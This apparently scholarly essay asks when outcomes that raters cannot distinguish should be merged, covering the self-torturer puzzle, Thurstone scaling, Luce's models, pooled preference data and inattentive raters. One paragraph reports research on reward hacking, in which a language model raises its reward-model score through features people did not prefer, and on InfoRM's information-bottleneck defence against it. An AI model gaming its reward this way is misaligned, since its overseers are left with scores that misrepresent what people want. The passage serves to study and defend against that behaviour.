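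The two theories differ over what one may do to people without their noticing. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine everyone giving one cent to the same person, who becomes rich while nobody else notices a loss. They find this deceptive, partly because the loss may become noticeable in the long run. They note that Consistency does not justify the scheme, since it covers only cases in which one person's goods change. They object that Ng's axiom would justify a smaller version, in which one person loses a cent without noticing and a second person notices the gain. Ng replies that their own formula also justifies that transfer once it includes all side effects. He adds that his axiom does not justify the larger scheme, because fewer than half the people notice a benefit.

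Ng's other criticism is that Consistency is plausible only if people care about nothing except their own goods, because otherwise a change to one person's goods can affect others through envy, kindness or smoke. He proposes holding the other people's utilities fixed instead of their goods. The theorem then holds, but measuring everyone's utility takes more than data on what consumers buy.

Resolution also depends on a person's history. Argenziano and Gilboa describe a wine connoisseur and a layperson dividing a fine bottle and an ordinary one. The connoisseur notices more differences between the wines, so the formula gives the connoisseur the better bottle. This seems unfair if the connoisseur acquired a refined taste by being rich enough to drink good wine. They respond by taking the future into account, with a two-period model in which a person's sensitivity to good wine starts at $A$ and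 rises to $A + B(1 - e^{-w})$ after drinking a quantity $w$ of it. With $A = 0$ and $B = 1$, one unit of good wine raises sensitivity from 0 to 0.63. It can therefore be worth giving the layperson some good wine now, even though they cannot yet appreciate it. An abstraction built from the layperson's present ratings would put the two wines in the same class, and so would provide no reason to give them the better one.

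### Preference as choice

Economists who define preference by choice have a different reason to accept ties. If b and c lead to the same choices, they would say, there is no hidden fact about which one the drinker really prefers. Choice data alone do not show whether a direct tie means the person saw no difference or saw one and did not care about it. The model in Argenziano and Gilboa's 2016 paper assigns the two options nearby utilities in either case.

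Choices also leave much undetermined below the threshold. They fix roughly how many threshold-sized steps separate two distant outcomes, but within one step any increasing curve fits the choices equally well, provided that the same curve repeats in every step. Choices at a single threshold therefore cannot determine whether b lies a third or two thirds of the way from a to the next noticeable improvement, and someone who believes that preferences consist in such choices can reasonably say that the question has no answer.

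But this argument supports less merging than it seems to. The drinker also compares b and c with other cups, and chooses e over b but shows no preference between e and c. Argenziano and Gilboa's 2016 paper uses the comparison-profile rule, which treats two outcomes as equivalent only if they compare the same way with every alternative. Someone who thinks choices reveal everything about preference should therefore keep b and c apart. If the frequency of choices counts as well, the classes become finer still. Merging two cups just because they tie with each other requires a reason that choice data do not provide.

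The argument fits the leaded cup c\* better, because a drinker choosing on taste alone cannot tell it from c. But a drinker who had read a lab report would choose differently, and that would also be a choice. So the argument justifies merging c and c\* only if "choice" means the choices people have made, rather than all the choices one could in principle observe.

### Small losses and noisy labels

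Merging two outcomes can make sense even if the small difference between them is real. If they differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$, picking the worse one loses at most $\varepsilon$, and the reinforcement learning bounds extend this to long sequences of decisions. Separating them also takes many comparisons, and it would not make sense for a café to pay for these to avoid serving a cup that is worse by a hundredth of a sugar cube. However, the argument requires a known limit on the difference in value, and a tie provides one only for the qualities that affected the judgment. The tie between c and c\* limits the difference in taste but not the damage from lead.

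A finer set of classes can also predict less accurately. Suppose raters approve of one outcome 50% of the time and another 53%, and a researcher collects 100 ratings of each. Estimating the two rates separately gives a typical error of about 5 percentage points, more than the difference between them. Giving both outcomes their pooled rate reduces the typical error to 3.8 points. Pooling adds a fixed error of 1.5 points to each estimate but halves the variance, and it remains more accurate until there are about 550 ratings of each outcome. Noise is therefore a good reason to merge similar outcomes only when ratings are scarce.

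The information bottleneck, a method from machine learning, makes this kind of trade-off explicit. Let $X$ be an outcome in full detail, $Y$ the label a rater gives and $S$ a summary of $X$. The method looks for the summary that maximises

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(S;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one variable carries about another, and $\beta$ is the penalty for each bit of detail kept. When $\beta$ is very close to zero, the best summary is the minimal sufficient statistic for the label. With a larger $\beta$, the best summary also merges outcomes that predict slightly different labels.

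For example, suppose two outcomes are equally common, so recording which one occurred takes one bit. If their approval rates are 50% and 53%, that bit carries only about 0.0006 bits of information about the label. If the rates are 50% and 90%, it carries about 0.15 bits. If each distinction must be either kept whole or dropped, a penalty of 0.01 per recorded bit drops the first and keeps the second. The penalty sets the resolution of the abstraction, and the ratings do not determine what the penalty should be.

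Yuchun Miao and colleagues applied the method to language models in InfoRM (2024). A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. The language model may learn to raise its score through features unrelated to what people preferred, which is called reward hacking. InfoRM compresses each answer into an internal summary and penalises information that does not help predict the preference label. The team tested reward models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and reported that the bottleneck reduced reward hacking. They also found that hacked answers tended to be outliers among the summaries. In 2025 the same group used this finding to penalise answers whose summaries lie far from those of ordinary answers.

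These results support compression as a protection against accidental patterns in the training data, but they are not evidence that the discarded details are unimportant to people. If raters favour long answers because they look thorough, length predicts the labels and the bottleneck tends to keep it. The bottleneck tends to discard whether a dose in medical advice is correct if raters cannot spot a wrong one, because that detail does not help to predict their labels.

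### Sums of unnoticeable steps

The most serious objection to ignoring unnoticeable differences is that they can accumulate. In *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never move down. Each step seems worthwhile because it brings a lot of money and no noticeable increase in pain. Eventually, though, he is rich and in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to get back to 0.

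Voorhoeve and Binmore describe the general pattern in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. An action brings a significant benefit and negligible harm each time, however often one has already taken it, but the harm from taking it many times outweighs the benefits. The man's preferences are then circular, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first setting to the last.

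How much this weakens the case for merging depends on the rule used to draw the classes. Chaining puts all 1,001 settings in one class, so the man has only the money to go by and moves up to the highest setting. Binning does better. Suppose he notices a difference only when it exceeds 50 settings. There are then about 20 just noticeable differences between 0 and 1,000, and bins of 50 settings preserve most of them. Moving up one bin earns him $500,000 and increases his pain by about one noticeable difference, so he can stop when that is no longer a good bargain. Edgeworth's unit works the same way if one counts the units between distant settings and doesn't start again from zero at every step.

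In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit spreads the steps among many people. In Spiekermann's simplified version, a large group of torturers can each press a button once. Each press raises the shock by an equal share of 1,000 volts, and the victim cannot tell whether any particular torturer has pressed. If they all press, the pain is excruciating, but each torturer can claim to have made no difference.

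Spiekermann shows that four plausible claims conflict here:

- Whether an act is wrong depends only on what it changes, given what everyone else does.
- A wrong act must cause some harm that the victim experiences, or at least risk causing it.
- There are cases in which no single contribution changes the victim's experience but all of them together do.
- Contributing to the torture is wrong.

Spiekermann accepts that experienced pain can behave like Luce's coffee, with intransitive ties between neighbouring levels. He gives up the first claim instead, and suggests that an act can be wrong because of what it could cause together with other acts. Parfit also allows an act to be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Spiekermann reports an objection from Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka that Parfit has to pick out the set of acts that does the least harm while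 assuming that adding or removing one act makes no difference.

On Spiekermann's view, it may be accurate to put neighbouring voltages in the same class when describing how they feel, but it is a mistake to judge each act by whether it moves the victim into a different class. Anyone deciding whether to press also has to know the total.

### Detecting a step indirectly

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argue that Quinn's reasoning goes wrong and apply their diagnosis to cases like Parfit's. They reply that someone who cannot detect a step directly may still be able to detect it indirectly. In the version with a threshold of 50 settings, the man cannot tell 300 from 301 by comparing them directly, but he can tell 300 from 351 and cannot tell 301 from 351. The two settings therefore differ in a way that affects what he notices, so he has some reason to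 care which of them he is on.

This reply accepts the principle behind comparison profiles. Settings 300 and 301 tie when compared directly but have different profiles, as cups b and c do. Anyone who uses the reply to explain what the self-torturer overlooks can no longer merge outcomes merely because they tie. But the reply helps only with differences that appear in some comparison, so it does not help with c and c\*.

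Real thresholds are not sharp, so the man would have to rely on how often he notices a difference. If 50 settings make one just noticeable difference, then by Thurstone's formula he would pick the stronger of two neighbouring settings about 50.5% of the time. He would need roughly 35,000 comparisons to distinguish that rate from guessing. He could detect the step in principle, but he could hardly make that many comparisons while deciding once a week whether to take $10,000.

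A defender of merging can also reply, as Fara's critics can about the coffee, that 300 and 301 feel exactly alike even though their profiles differ. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, notes that earlier replies to such cases also face challenges about the reliability of people's reports and the treatment of vagueness. Philosophers disagree about how far the self-torturer puzzle depends on vagueness. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman deny that it rests on the sorites paradox, in which removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that they fail to show that the puzzle is independent of the paradox.

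Elga gives an argument that does not depend on anyone detecting a difference. Suppose a machine can cause discomfort at levels from 0 to 1,000, and a fair lottery with tickets numbered 1 to 1,000 decides the level. Under option X, the level equals the number on the winning ticket. Under option Y, the level is one less than that number, so X is one level higher than Y whichever ticket is drawn. If one extra level never makes the victim worse off, then choosing X over Y is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off, and it seems permissible.

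X and Y give levels 1 to 999 with the same probability. The only difference is that X has a 1 in 1,000 chance of horrible discomfort, while Y has a 1 in 1,000 chance of none. X is plainly worse for the victim, so choosing it over Y isn't permissible. One of the assumptions must therefore be false. Either some single step makes the victim worse off, or an act can be wrong even though it is guaranteed not to make the victim worse off.

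Elga's argument undermines the claim that merging neighbouring levels has no downside. It does not settle where to draw the boundaries between classes, because he does not identify which step does the harm, and his argument allows that there may be no definite answer. A defender of merging who insists that no step is worse for the victim has to give up the principle that such a step can therefore be ignored. I think it is better to admit that merging has a small downside and argue that the benefits outweigh it. The self-torturer can accept coarse classes on those terms, as long as he keeps count of how many he has crossed.

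### Ratings of experiences and ratings of facts

The view is most convincing when people rate an experience they are having and the experience is all that matters. Someone comparing two mattresses, two room temperatures or two doses of a painkiller is a good judge of which feels better. If they notice no difference and the options have no other effects, there is little reason to keep the options in separate classes. Spiekermann similarly limits the claim that an act is wrong only if it causes experienced harm, finding it most plausible where the act has no other bad effects.

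Even then, the rating has to cover the right period. Two mattresses may feel the same for ten minutes in a shop but not after a month of sleeping on them. Similarly, people who don't miss the donated cents today may miss them later. Someone who thinks only experience matters should care about later experiences too, and a tie in the shop does not show that those will be the same.

The view is least convincing when a rating is used as a proxy for facts the rater does not experience. Ng sets aside cases where ignorance makes people's preferences diverge from their welfare, and says that welfare is what ultimately matters in those cases. By that standard, cups c and c\* belong in different classes, because the lead will affect how the drinker feels later even though it does not affect the taste. The same applies to a patient who rates two medical answers equally clear when one gives a dangerous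 dose, or a resident who likes two bridge designs equally when one of the bridges will collapse. Their ratings may be accurate about clarity and looks, but neither person has any reason to treat the two options as the same.

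## The case for recovering a finer scale from many ratings

A drinker who cannot tell cup b from cup c may still pick c slightly more often over many tastings. Some people take this as evidence of a scale finer than any single judgment. They treat a tie, or a preference that reverses the next day, as a noisy reading of that scale. Similarly, a kitchen scale that wobbles by a few grams can't separate 500 grams of flour from 501 in one weighing, but the average of enough weighings can. An abstraction built on this view merges two outcomes only if their long-run choice rates are identical. Cups b and c therefore go in different classes, and so do neighbouring settings on the self-torturer's device. The view holds only if small differences shift choices that raters experience as guesses, and if the raters' errors cancel out.

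### From noisy impressions to choice rates

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) set out five versions of his model of noisy impressions. In the simplest, Case V, the impressions of all outcomes have the same spread $s$ and vary independently. The difference between the impressions of $i$ and $j$ is also normal, with mean $q_i - q_j$ and variance $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$. The rater picks $i$ whenever this difference is positive, which gives the earlier formula for the choice rate, $\Phi((q_i - q_j)/\sigma)$, with $\sigma = s\sqrt{2}$.

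When the two positions are equal, the rate is exactly one half. Because $\Phi$ rises everywhere, any difference, however small, moves the rate away from one half. Two outcomes with the same position are also chosen at the same rate against any third outcome. So if the prediction target is the full set of choice rates, each equivalence class consists of the outcomes that share a position, and $q$ is the minimal sufficient statistic.

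Detecting a small difference takes a lot of data. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 50%, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of comparisons needed is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{4\,(p - \tfrac12)^2},$$

where $p$ is the true choice rate. The 1.96 is how many standard errors from 50% a result must lie to pass the test, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that makes it pass four times out of five.

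| Difference, in just noticeable differences | Choice rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | about 30 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 110 |
| 0.1 | 52.7% | about 2,700 |
| 0.01 | 50.3% | about 270,000 |

Detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many comparisons. A drinker who compared the same two cups ten times a day would need nine months to establish a difference of a tenth of a unit. Researchers usually pool judgments from many raters instead. Thurstone treats this separately, as Case II, because it needs an additional assumption about how impressions vary across a group.

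### What the recovered scale measures

Case V assumes that all outcomes are equally easy to judge. Thurstone's general law allows each outcome its own spread and lets the errors in a comparison be correlated:

$$q_1 - q_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $x_{12}$ is the choice rate converted to standard deviations (0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75%), $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads, and $r$ is the correlation. A rater in a generous mood may think better of both handwriting samples, which makes $r$ positive. The mood largely cancels when the rater compares the samples, but it would raise both scores if the rater scored them separately. Contrast lowers $r$, because a very good sample can make the one beside it look worse.

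Unequal spreads can distort the estimated distances between outcomes. If two outcomes are one unit apart and each has a spread of 1, raters choose the better one 76% of the time. If the better one is harder to judge and has a spread of 3, the rate falls to 62%, and a researcher who assumes equal spreads, as in Thurstone's Case V, will put the outcomes about 0.45 units apart. The order is still right, because raters choose the better outcome more than half the time. Pooled choices are therefore better evidence that two outcomes differ than of how much they differ. Thurstone recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling.

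He also called the scale "at best an artificial construct," which he spaced so that the impressions of any one item follow a normal distribution. Someone who thinks the drinker has no exact preference between b and c can accept all of his mathematics and regard $q$ as a convenient summary of what the drinker tends to choose. Separating b from c would then describe the drinker's behaviour more finely but might not represent anything the drinker values.

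The scale has testable consequences. If raters choose A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, Case V implies that they choose A over C 91% of the time. A rate of 75% for A over C would show that the three outcomes don't fit on a single Case V scale. Thurstone thought that testing whether the normal distribution fits better than other distributions might yield the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement.

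### Do unnoticed differences affect choices?

Thurstone assumed that a rater acts on every difference between impressions, but conceded that this is probably not quite right when the difference is very small. The alternative is a sensory threshold, with differences below it never affecting the rater's judgment. In that case the rater is guessing, and averaging even a million guesses would not recover the difference.

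John Swets, Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall devised a test of this in 1961, which Solomon (2007) describes in *Contrast discrimination*. Observers knew that a faint visual target would appear in one of four time intervals. They named the interval they thought most likely and then gave a second choice.

The second choices are informative because two theories make different predictions about them. High-threshold theory holds that the observer either detects the target or senses nothing. An observer whose first choice is wrong must have sensed nothing, so the second choice is a guess among the three remaining intervals and should be right a third of the time. Signal-detection theory, which has much in common with Thurstone's model, holds that every interval produces some impression, even an empty one. When an empty interval happens to produce the strongest impression, the target will often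 produce the second strongest. If all the impressions have the same spread and 55% of first choices are right, second choices should be right in about 55% of the remaining trials.

Swets and colleagues found that second choices were correct more often than chance, which contradicts high-threshold theory. The equal-spread version of signal detection did not fit either, because it predicts more accurate second choices than they observed. The model fit well when they assumed that the spread grows by a quarter of a unit for every unit of signal strength. Similar data can also arise if the observer is monitoring several irrelevant sensory channels, or if there is a low threshold that noise alone sometimes exceeds.

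Solomon repeated the test with striped patches flashed at four positions on a screen for 0.18 seconds. For faint patches on a blank background, two of three observers gave results much like those from 1961, with the spread growing by 0.26 to 0.28 per unit. The second choices of the third observer, Solomon himself, fitted a high threshold. He considers whether he had been making them more or less at random, but reaches no firm conclusion. Earlier attempts at replication also had mixed results. In one, second choices beat chance for only one of three observers.

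Solomon also had observers pick the patch with the highest contrast when all four were clearly visible. This is closer to rating outcomes, where a rater can usually see both options and must decide which is better. Second choices tended to be more accurate than they were for faint patches, and the estimated growth in spread was smaller, at 0.09 to 0.21. The results show that someone who answers wrongly can still have useful information about the right answer, but they come from four people judging contrast, so they don't establish that judgments of value work the same way.

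Pooling can work even if raters have a threshold, as long as noise affects their impressions before the threshold is applied. Suppose a rater follows an impression only when the two outcomes seem to differ by at least one just noticeable difference, and otherwise tosses a coin. A true difference of a tenth of a unit will sometimes combine with noise to exceed the threshold, more often in the right direction than the wrong one. The threshold lowers the rate of correct choices from 52.7% to 52.1% and raises the number of comparisons needed to establish the difference from about 2,700 to about 4,300. If the threshold were perfectly sharp and nothing varied from one trial to the next, raters would split exactly 50/50 on every pair that differed by less than the threshold, and no amount of data would show which outcome was better.

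### What a "can't tell" button discards

A forced choice records which way a rater leans, even when the rater would call the answer a guess. A "can't tell" button lets the rater record a tie instead. If the abstraction then puts tied outcomes in the same class, it loses the small leans that pooling many ratings could have added up.

The tie button also adds information, because it records that the rater's impression was weak. If a pair differs by a tenth of a unit and a rater presses the button whenever the apparent difference is less than one unit, the rater will press it about half the time. A researcher who counts wins and losses among the other answers then needs about 2,100 judgments in total, compared with 2,700 when raters must choose and follow even faint impressions. But if raters are very cautious and use a cut-off of three units, they press the button on 96% of trials, and the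 researcher needs about 7,000 judgments. Raters also differ in how sure they want to be before they choose, so the number of ties partly measures caution.

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured how people use such a button. Five participants each judged the same 105 pairs of videos of a simulated four-legged robot. They chose which video came closer in body height and tilt to a reference video of the desired posture, or answered "Can't decide". Participants were undecided about 60% of the time on the pairs that were hardest to tell apart. When they did choose, more than 80% of their choices were correct at every level of difficulty. Nobody was undecided once the difference exceeded 0.4 on the researchers' scale.

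The results suggest that many of the ties would be recoverable. If participants choose on 40% of the hardest pairs, get 80% of those right, and guess at random when forced to answer the rest, they would be right 62% of the time overall. About 130 comparisons would be enough to distinguish that from chance. The true rate could be higher, because nobody forced the undecided participants to choose and their guesses might have beaten chance. However, the correct answer came from a formula that gave height and tilt equal weight, while participants could weigh them as they liked, so some of the errors may reflect different priorities.

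Kadokawa and colleagues' method drops undecided pairs when it estimates what people prefer, and uses them to train a second model that predicts which pairs people will be able to judge. The robot then learns to move in ways that produce easier comparisons. This is an efficient way to teach a robot to walk, but it does not try to recover small differences. In most of their experiments, they replaced the participants with a simulated rater that had a sharp threshold and no noise. As they raised the threshold, learning took more comparisons and eventually failed.

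### Luce's threshold model and his error-prone model

*Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018) combines Luce's two accounts of imperfect discrimination. Luce's 1956 semiorder model does not specify what a person does when two options tie. In his 1959 model, the person can always make a mistake. Each option $x$ has a positive utility $v(x)$, and the person picks from a menu with probabilities proportional to utility, so the odds of choosing $x$ over $y$ are $v(x)$ to $v(y)$. For pairs, this is the Bradley–Terry model with $v = e^r$.

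Suppose the five cups have utilities that rise by 20% at each step: 10 for a, 12 for b, 14.4 for c, 17.3 for d and 20.7 for e. Under the 1959 model, the drinker picks c over b 55% of the time, so the cups differ even though they are hard to tell apart. But the model also implies that the drinker picks a over e 33% of the time, which is implausible for someone who can plainly taste that e is better. Horan notes that the model gives even an option far worse than every alternative some chance of being chosen.

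We can connect the two accounts by picking a detection rate and saying that one cup beats another if the drinker chooses it at least that often. Horan explains that Luce considered relations of this kind in 1959, and that Fred Roberts later studied when a whole family of them are semiorders. With a rate of 60%, one cup beats another if its utility is at least 1.5 times as high. This gives exactly the three preferences in the earlier table: d over a, e over a and e over b. With a rate of 75%, no cup beats any other, and with 54%, every cup beats all those below it. The drinker's choices are the same in each case, so whoever picks the rate decides how many ties there are.

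In Horan's combined model, the person first uses a semiorder to eliminate every option that is clearly worse than another on the menu, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to $v$. If the drinker eliminates any cup whose utility is less than 1/1.6 of another's, they will never choose a over e, but they will still choose c over b 55% of the time. Horan proves that a pattern of choices fits this model if and only if it satisfies two conditions from Luce's 1959 book. The first describes how choices from a large menu relate to choices from a smaller one, including when some options have no chance of being chosen. The second is a transitivity condition: if the person picks x over y and y over z at least half the time, and always makes one of these choices, then they always pick x over z.

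In the combined model, pooled choices can also show how far apart two options are, even when one always wins. The drinker always picks e over a, so direct comparisons don't show how much better e is. But c beats a at odds of 1.44 to 1, and e beats c at the same odds, so multiplying the odds gives e about 2.07 times the utility of a. A researcher can put the cups on a common scale this way only if they are linked by a chain of pairs in which either option sometimes wins. Such chains are also why the chaining rule puts all five cups in one class.

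A gap in the chain splits the scale. Suppose the cups with between two and four cubes of sugar are missing from Luce's series, and the drinker always prefers any cup on one side of the gap to any cup on the other. Horan proves that the choices then determine the relative utilities within each group but not between the groups. The same would happen with any outcomes that fall into two groups, if everybody always prefers any outcome in one group to any in the other. Ratings could reveal fine differences within each group and still leave open whether the difference between the groups is small or enormous.

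### Noise between raters and within one rater

So far every rater has had the same slight lean. A pooled choice rate can also conceal large differences between raters. Suppose 5% of raters notice a defect and always reject the outcome that has it, while the other 95% guess. The pooled rate for the sound outcome is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 52.5\%,$$

and about 3,100 ratings will establish that it is above 50%. If nobody notices the defect, the rate is exactly 50%, and further ratings only confirm that more precisely. Pooling can therefore separate c from the leaded c\* if a few drinkers know about the lead or can somehow detect it.

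Another problem is that the size of a difference on a scale built from pooled choices depends on how many raters noticed it as well as on how much it matters. A rate of 52.5% puts the outcomes about 0.09 just noticeable differences apart, whether a few raters noticed poison or every rater had a faint preference for slightly sweeter coffee. Raters have revealed a difference in both cases, but the scale treats the cases alike even though the coffee preference is trivial.

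Researchers can tell the two cases apart by having each rater judge the same pair repeatedly. If each rater judges it 20 times, those who notice the defect will choose the sound outcome every time, which a guesser does about once in a million attempts. Fewer repeats can also help. When the whole group has the same faint lean, two answers agree about 50.1% of the time, whether they come from one person or from two. When 5% notice the defect and the others guess, answers from two different people still agree about 50.1% of the time, but two answers from the same person agree 52.5% of the time. If raters agree with themselves more often than with each other, that is a sign that they see or want different things. Most preference data contain only one answer per person for each pair, so researchers cannot use them to make this comparison.

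Pooling can even merge outcomes that everybody distinguishes. If half the drinkers clearly prefer sweet coffee and half clearly prefer bitter coffee, the pooled choice rate is 50%, just as it would be if nobody could taste the difference. When Thurstone extended his law to groups, he warned that it is safe to assume a normal distribution of impressions only if the group isn't divided by prejudices for or against particular features.

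Finer ratings can reveal divisions among raters that an approval rate hides. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical abortion policy and traffic policy that each have 60% approval. On a scale with more points, ratings of the abortion policy might cluster at the extremes while ratings of the traffic policy stay near the middle. An abstraction that predicts only the approval rate puts the two policies in the same class, while one that predicts the full distribution of ratings distinguishes them.

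Researchers collected ratings from 39 people in Thailand on 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics at family gatherings. The ratings used an eleven-point scale from −5 to +5, and the researchers derived binary and five-point versions from the same answers. They then used some participants' ratings to predict the distribution of the others' ratings. One method adjusted the small group's distribution towards a prior guess, and the other trained a model to find patterns in the individual answers. The two methods did about equally well with binary ratings. The trained model needed about 44% fewer raters to match the simpler method with five-point ratings, and 54% fewer with eleven-point ratings.

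The gain comes from using information that simple averaging leaves out. To estimate what share of people would give a rating of 2 or less, averaging counts how many raters did so. It doesn't use whether the rest answered 3 or 5, which may help predict how the wider group would answer. So a finer rating format can partly substitute for more raters. But Kagrecha and colleagues tested predictions of what other people would answer. Their results don't show that the answers come from one underlying scale, and could have been the same if every participant had missed the same fact.

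Errors that raters share are the hardest to remove. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider raters whose judgments shift under stress. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on how common it is. If $p_s$ is the choice rate of raters in state $s$, such as rested or exhausted, the pooled rate is the average of $p_s$ over the states in which people gave their ratings. Collecting more ratings averages out independent shifts that go in both directions, but it does not remove a persistent shift in one direction.

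Suppose rested raters choose the better of two outcomes 52.7% of the time, but exhausted raters choose it 45% of the time because the better outcome takes more effort to appreciate. If 40% of the ratings come from exhausted raters, the pooled rate is 49.6%, which puts the two outcomes in the wrong order. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions will only make that order look more certain.

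Smaller correlations also reduce the value of a large sample, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out. Suppose a company collects 2,700 ratings in batches of 100, and the correlation between ratings in the same batch is 0.01. By the standard formula for clustered samples, these ratings provide as much information as about 1,360 independent ones, half the number needed to detect a tenth of a just noticeable difference. Detecting the finest differences requires the most data, so it is also the most affected by weak correlations, which would hardly matter when detecting a larger difference.

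### Intransitive choices

A finer scale can explain why a rater ties b with c. It explains intransitive cycles less well, because no set of scores can fit them. If such cycles were only slips, they would disappear as a rater repeated the choices, but in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky reported cycles that persisted.

He used five gambles, with the chance of winning shown as the shaded part of a disc:

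| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The chances of winning neighbouring gambles differ by only 15 degrees of the disc, so Tversky expected some people to ignore the difference and take the larger prize. They would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. The chances for a and e differ by 60 degrees, and he expected the same people to choose e over a. He gave 18 students a preliminary test, picked eight who seemed inclined to choose this way, and had them make each of the ten comparisons 20 times over several weeks. Most of the eight showed the cycle in their majority choices. Because he selected them for this inclination, the experiment doesn't measure how common cycles are.

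Later researchers questioned whether the data show intransitive preferences. Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed them in 1985 with a more suitable statistical test and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober raised a more basic objection in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person whose preferences change between occasions can produce a cycle in their majority choices even if their ranking is transitive every time.

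Suppose a diner ranks three dishes as a, b, c on a third of days, as b, c, a on another third, and as c, a, b on the rest. The diner then prefers a to b on two days out of three, b to c on two days out of three, and c to a on two days out of three. Every day's ranking is transitive, but the majority choices go in a circle. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a weaker condition, which any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy:

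$$P(a \text{ over } b) + P(b \text{ over } c) + P(c \text{ over } a) \le 2.$$

A transitive ranking can contain at most two of these three preferences, so the average number cannot exceed two. The diner's rates add up to exactly two, which is within the limit, but three rates of 80% would add up to 2.4 and exceed it. The team reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies and found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with preferences that vary but are always transitive.

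Michael Birnbaum replied in the same year that choice rates alone cannot show whether a person's preferences are transitive. If a person follows the cycle in one direction in half the sessions and in the opposite direction in the other half, every rate is 50% and the condition holds, even though the person was never transitive. He also doubted the statistical tests' assumption that repeated answers are independent. He proposed analyzing the whole pattern of answers within each session and estimating how often people make errors. Regenwetter and colleagues defended their simpler test. The disagreement is mostly about method, since Birnbaum's experiments with similar gambles also found few people with persistent cycles.

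The reanalysis supports transitivity better than it supports the finer scale. Thurstone's Case V and the Bradley–Terry model give each outcome one position, so if a usually beats b and b usually beats c, then a must usually beat c. The diner's choices violate this overall, even though they are transitive on each day. A single scale fitted to those choices gives all three dishes the same score and predicts a rate of 50% for every pair. An abstraction that keeps only this score puts the dishes in one class, although the diner has a definite order of preference each day and would mind getting the wrong dish. More ratings won't separate the dishes, but recording what differs between the days might.

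Tversky's gamblers need a different remedy. They may perceive the prize and the chance of winning well enough to order the gambles on each, but combine the two differently depending on which gambles they are comparing. Estimating a scale for each would keep all five gambles in separate classes, but it would not determine which gamble a person should get. That depends on how much a larger prize is worth compared with a better chance, and the person's choices are inconsistent about that trade-off.

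## The case for leaving unresolved pairs unmerged

Suppose 100 people compare two medical answers and 50 pick each. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous dose that nobody noticed, or one may be kinder and the other more thorough, with no common scale for weighing the two qualities. All three cases produce the same split, but merging the answers is harmless only in the first. Some people conclude that an abstraction should merge two outcomes only when positive evidence shows that they have equal value, and should otherwise record the pair as unresolved.

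### Attention and the size of the gap

A model of inattentive raters in Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives this view its best formal support. Let $\Delta$ be the true gap between two outcomes, meaning the difference in value that a rater would find after taking in everything relevant. The log odds of choosing the first outcome are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta.$$

The attention multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ determines how strongly the true gap affects the choice, and it can differ from pair to pair. The default term $\eta$ covers any pull towards one option that is unrelated to this gap, such as its position on the screen or its confident tone. If $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is the same for every pair, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

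The equation comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of finding out more. If each unit of information costs $\kappa$, the theory multiplies the difference in payoff by $1/\kappa$. Attention is therefore low where checking is difficult. Verifying a dose takes longer than noticing a spelling mistake, so a wrong dose may affect choices less even though it matters far more. Xing offers the equation for overall choice rates as a simplified model and does not derive it from this theory.

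An even split means that $\ell$ is zero. This happens when the outcomes are equally good, when raters pay no attention to what distinguishes them, or when a default exactly cancels the part of the gap that raters notice. Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the log odds are about 0.4, and each row of this table explains the result equally well:

| Default towards A | Attention | True gap (A minus B) |
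|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | any | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row B is better, and raters choose A only because of the default. Xing proves that such explanations always exist. For any outcome values and attention multipliers, setting each default to $\ell - \beta\Delta$ makes the model reproduce the observed choice rates exactly. These explanations all predict the same choices, so neither a bigger reward model nor a larger sample can distinguish them. If defaults were ruled out, a majority would always favour the better outcome, but the size of the gap would remain unknown, and an exact 50% split would not show which outcome is better.

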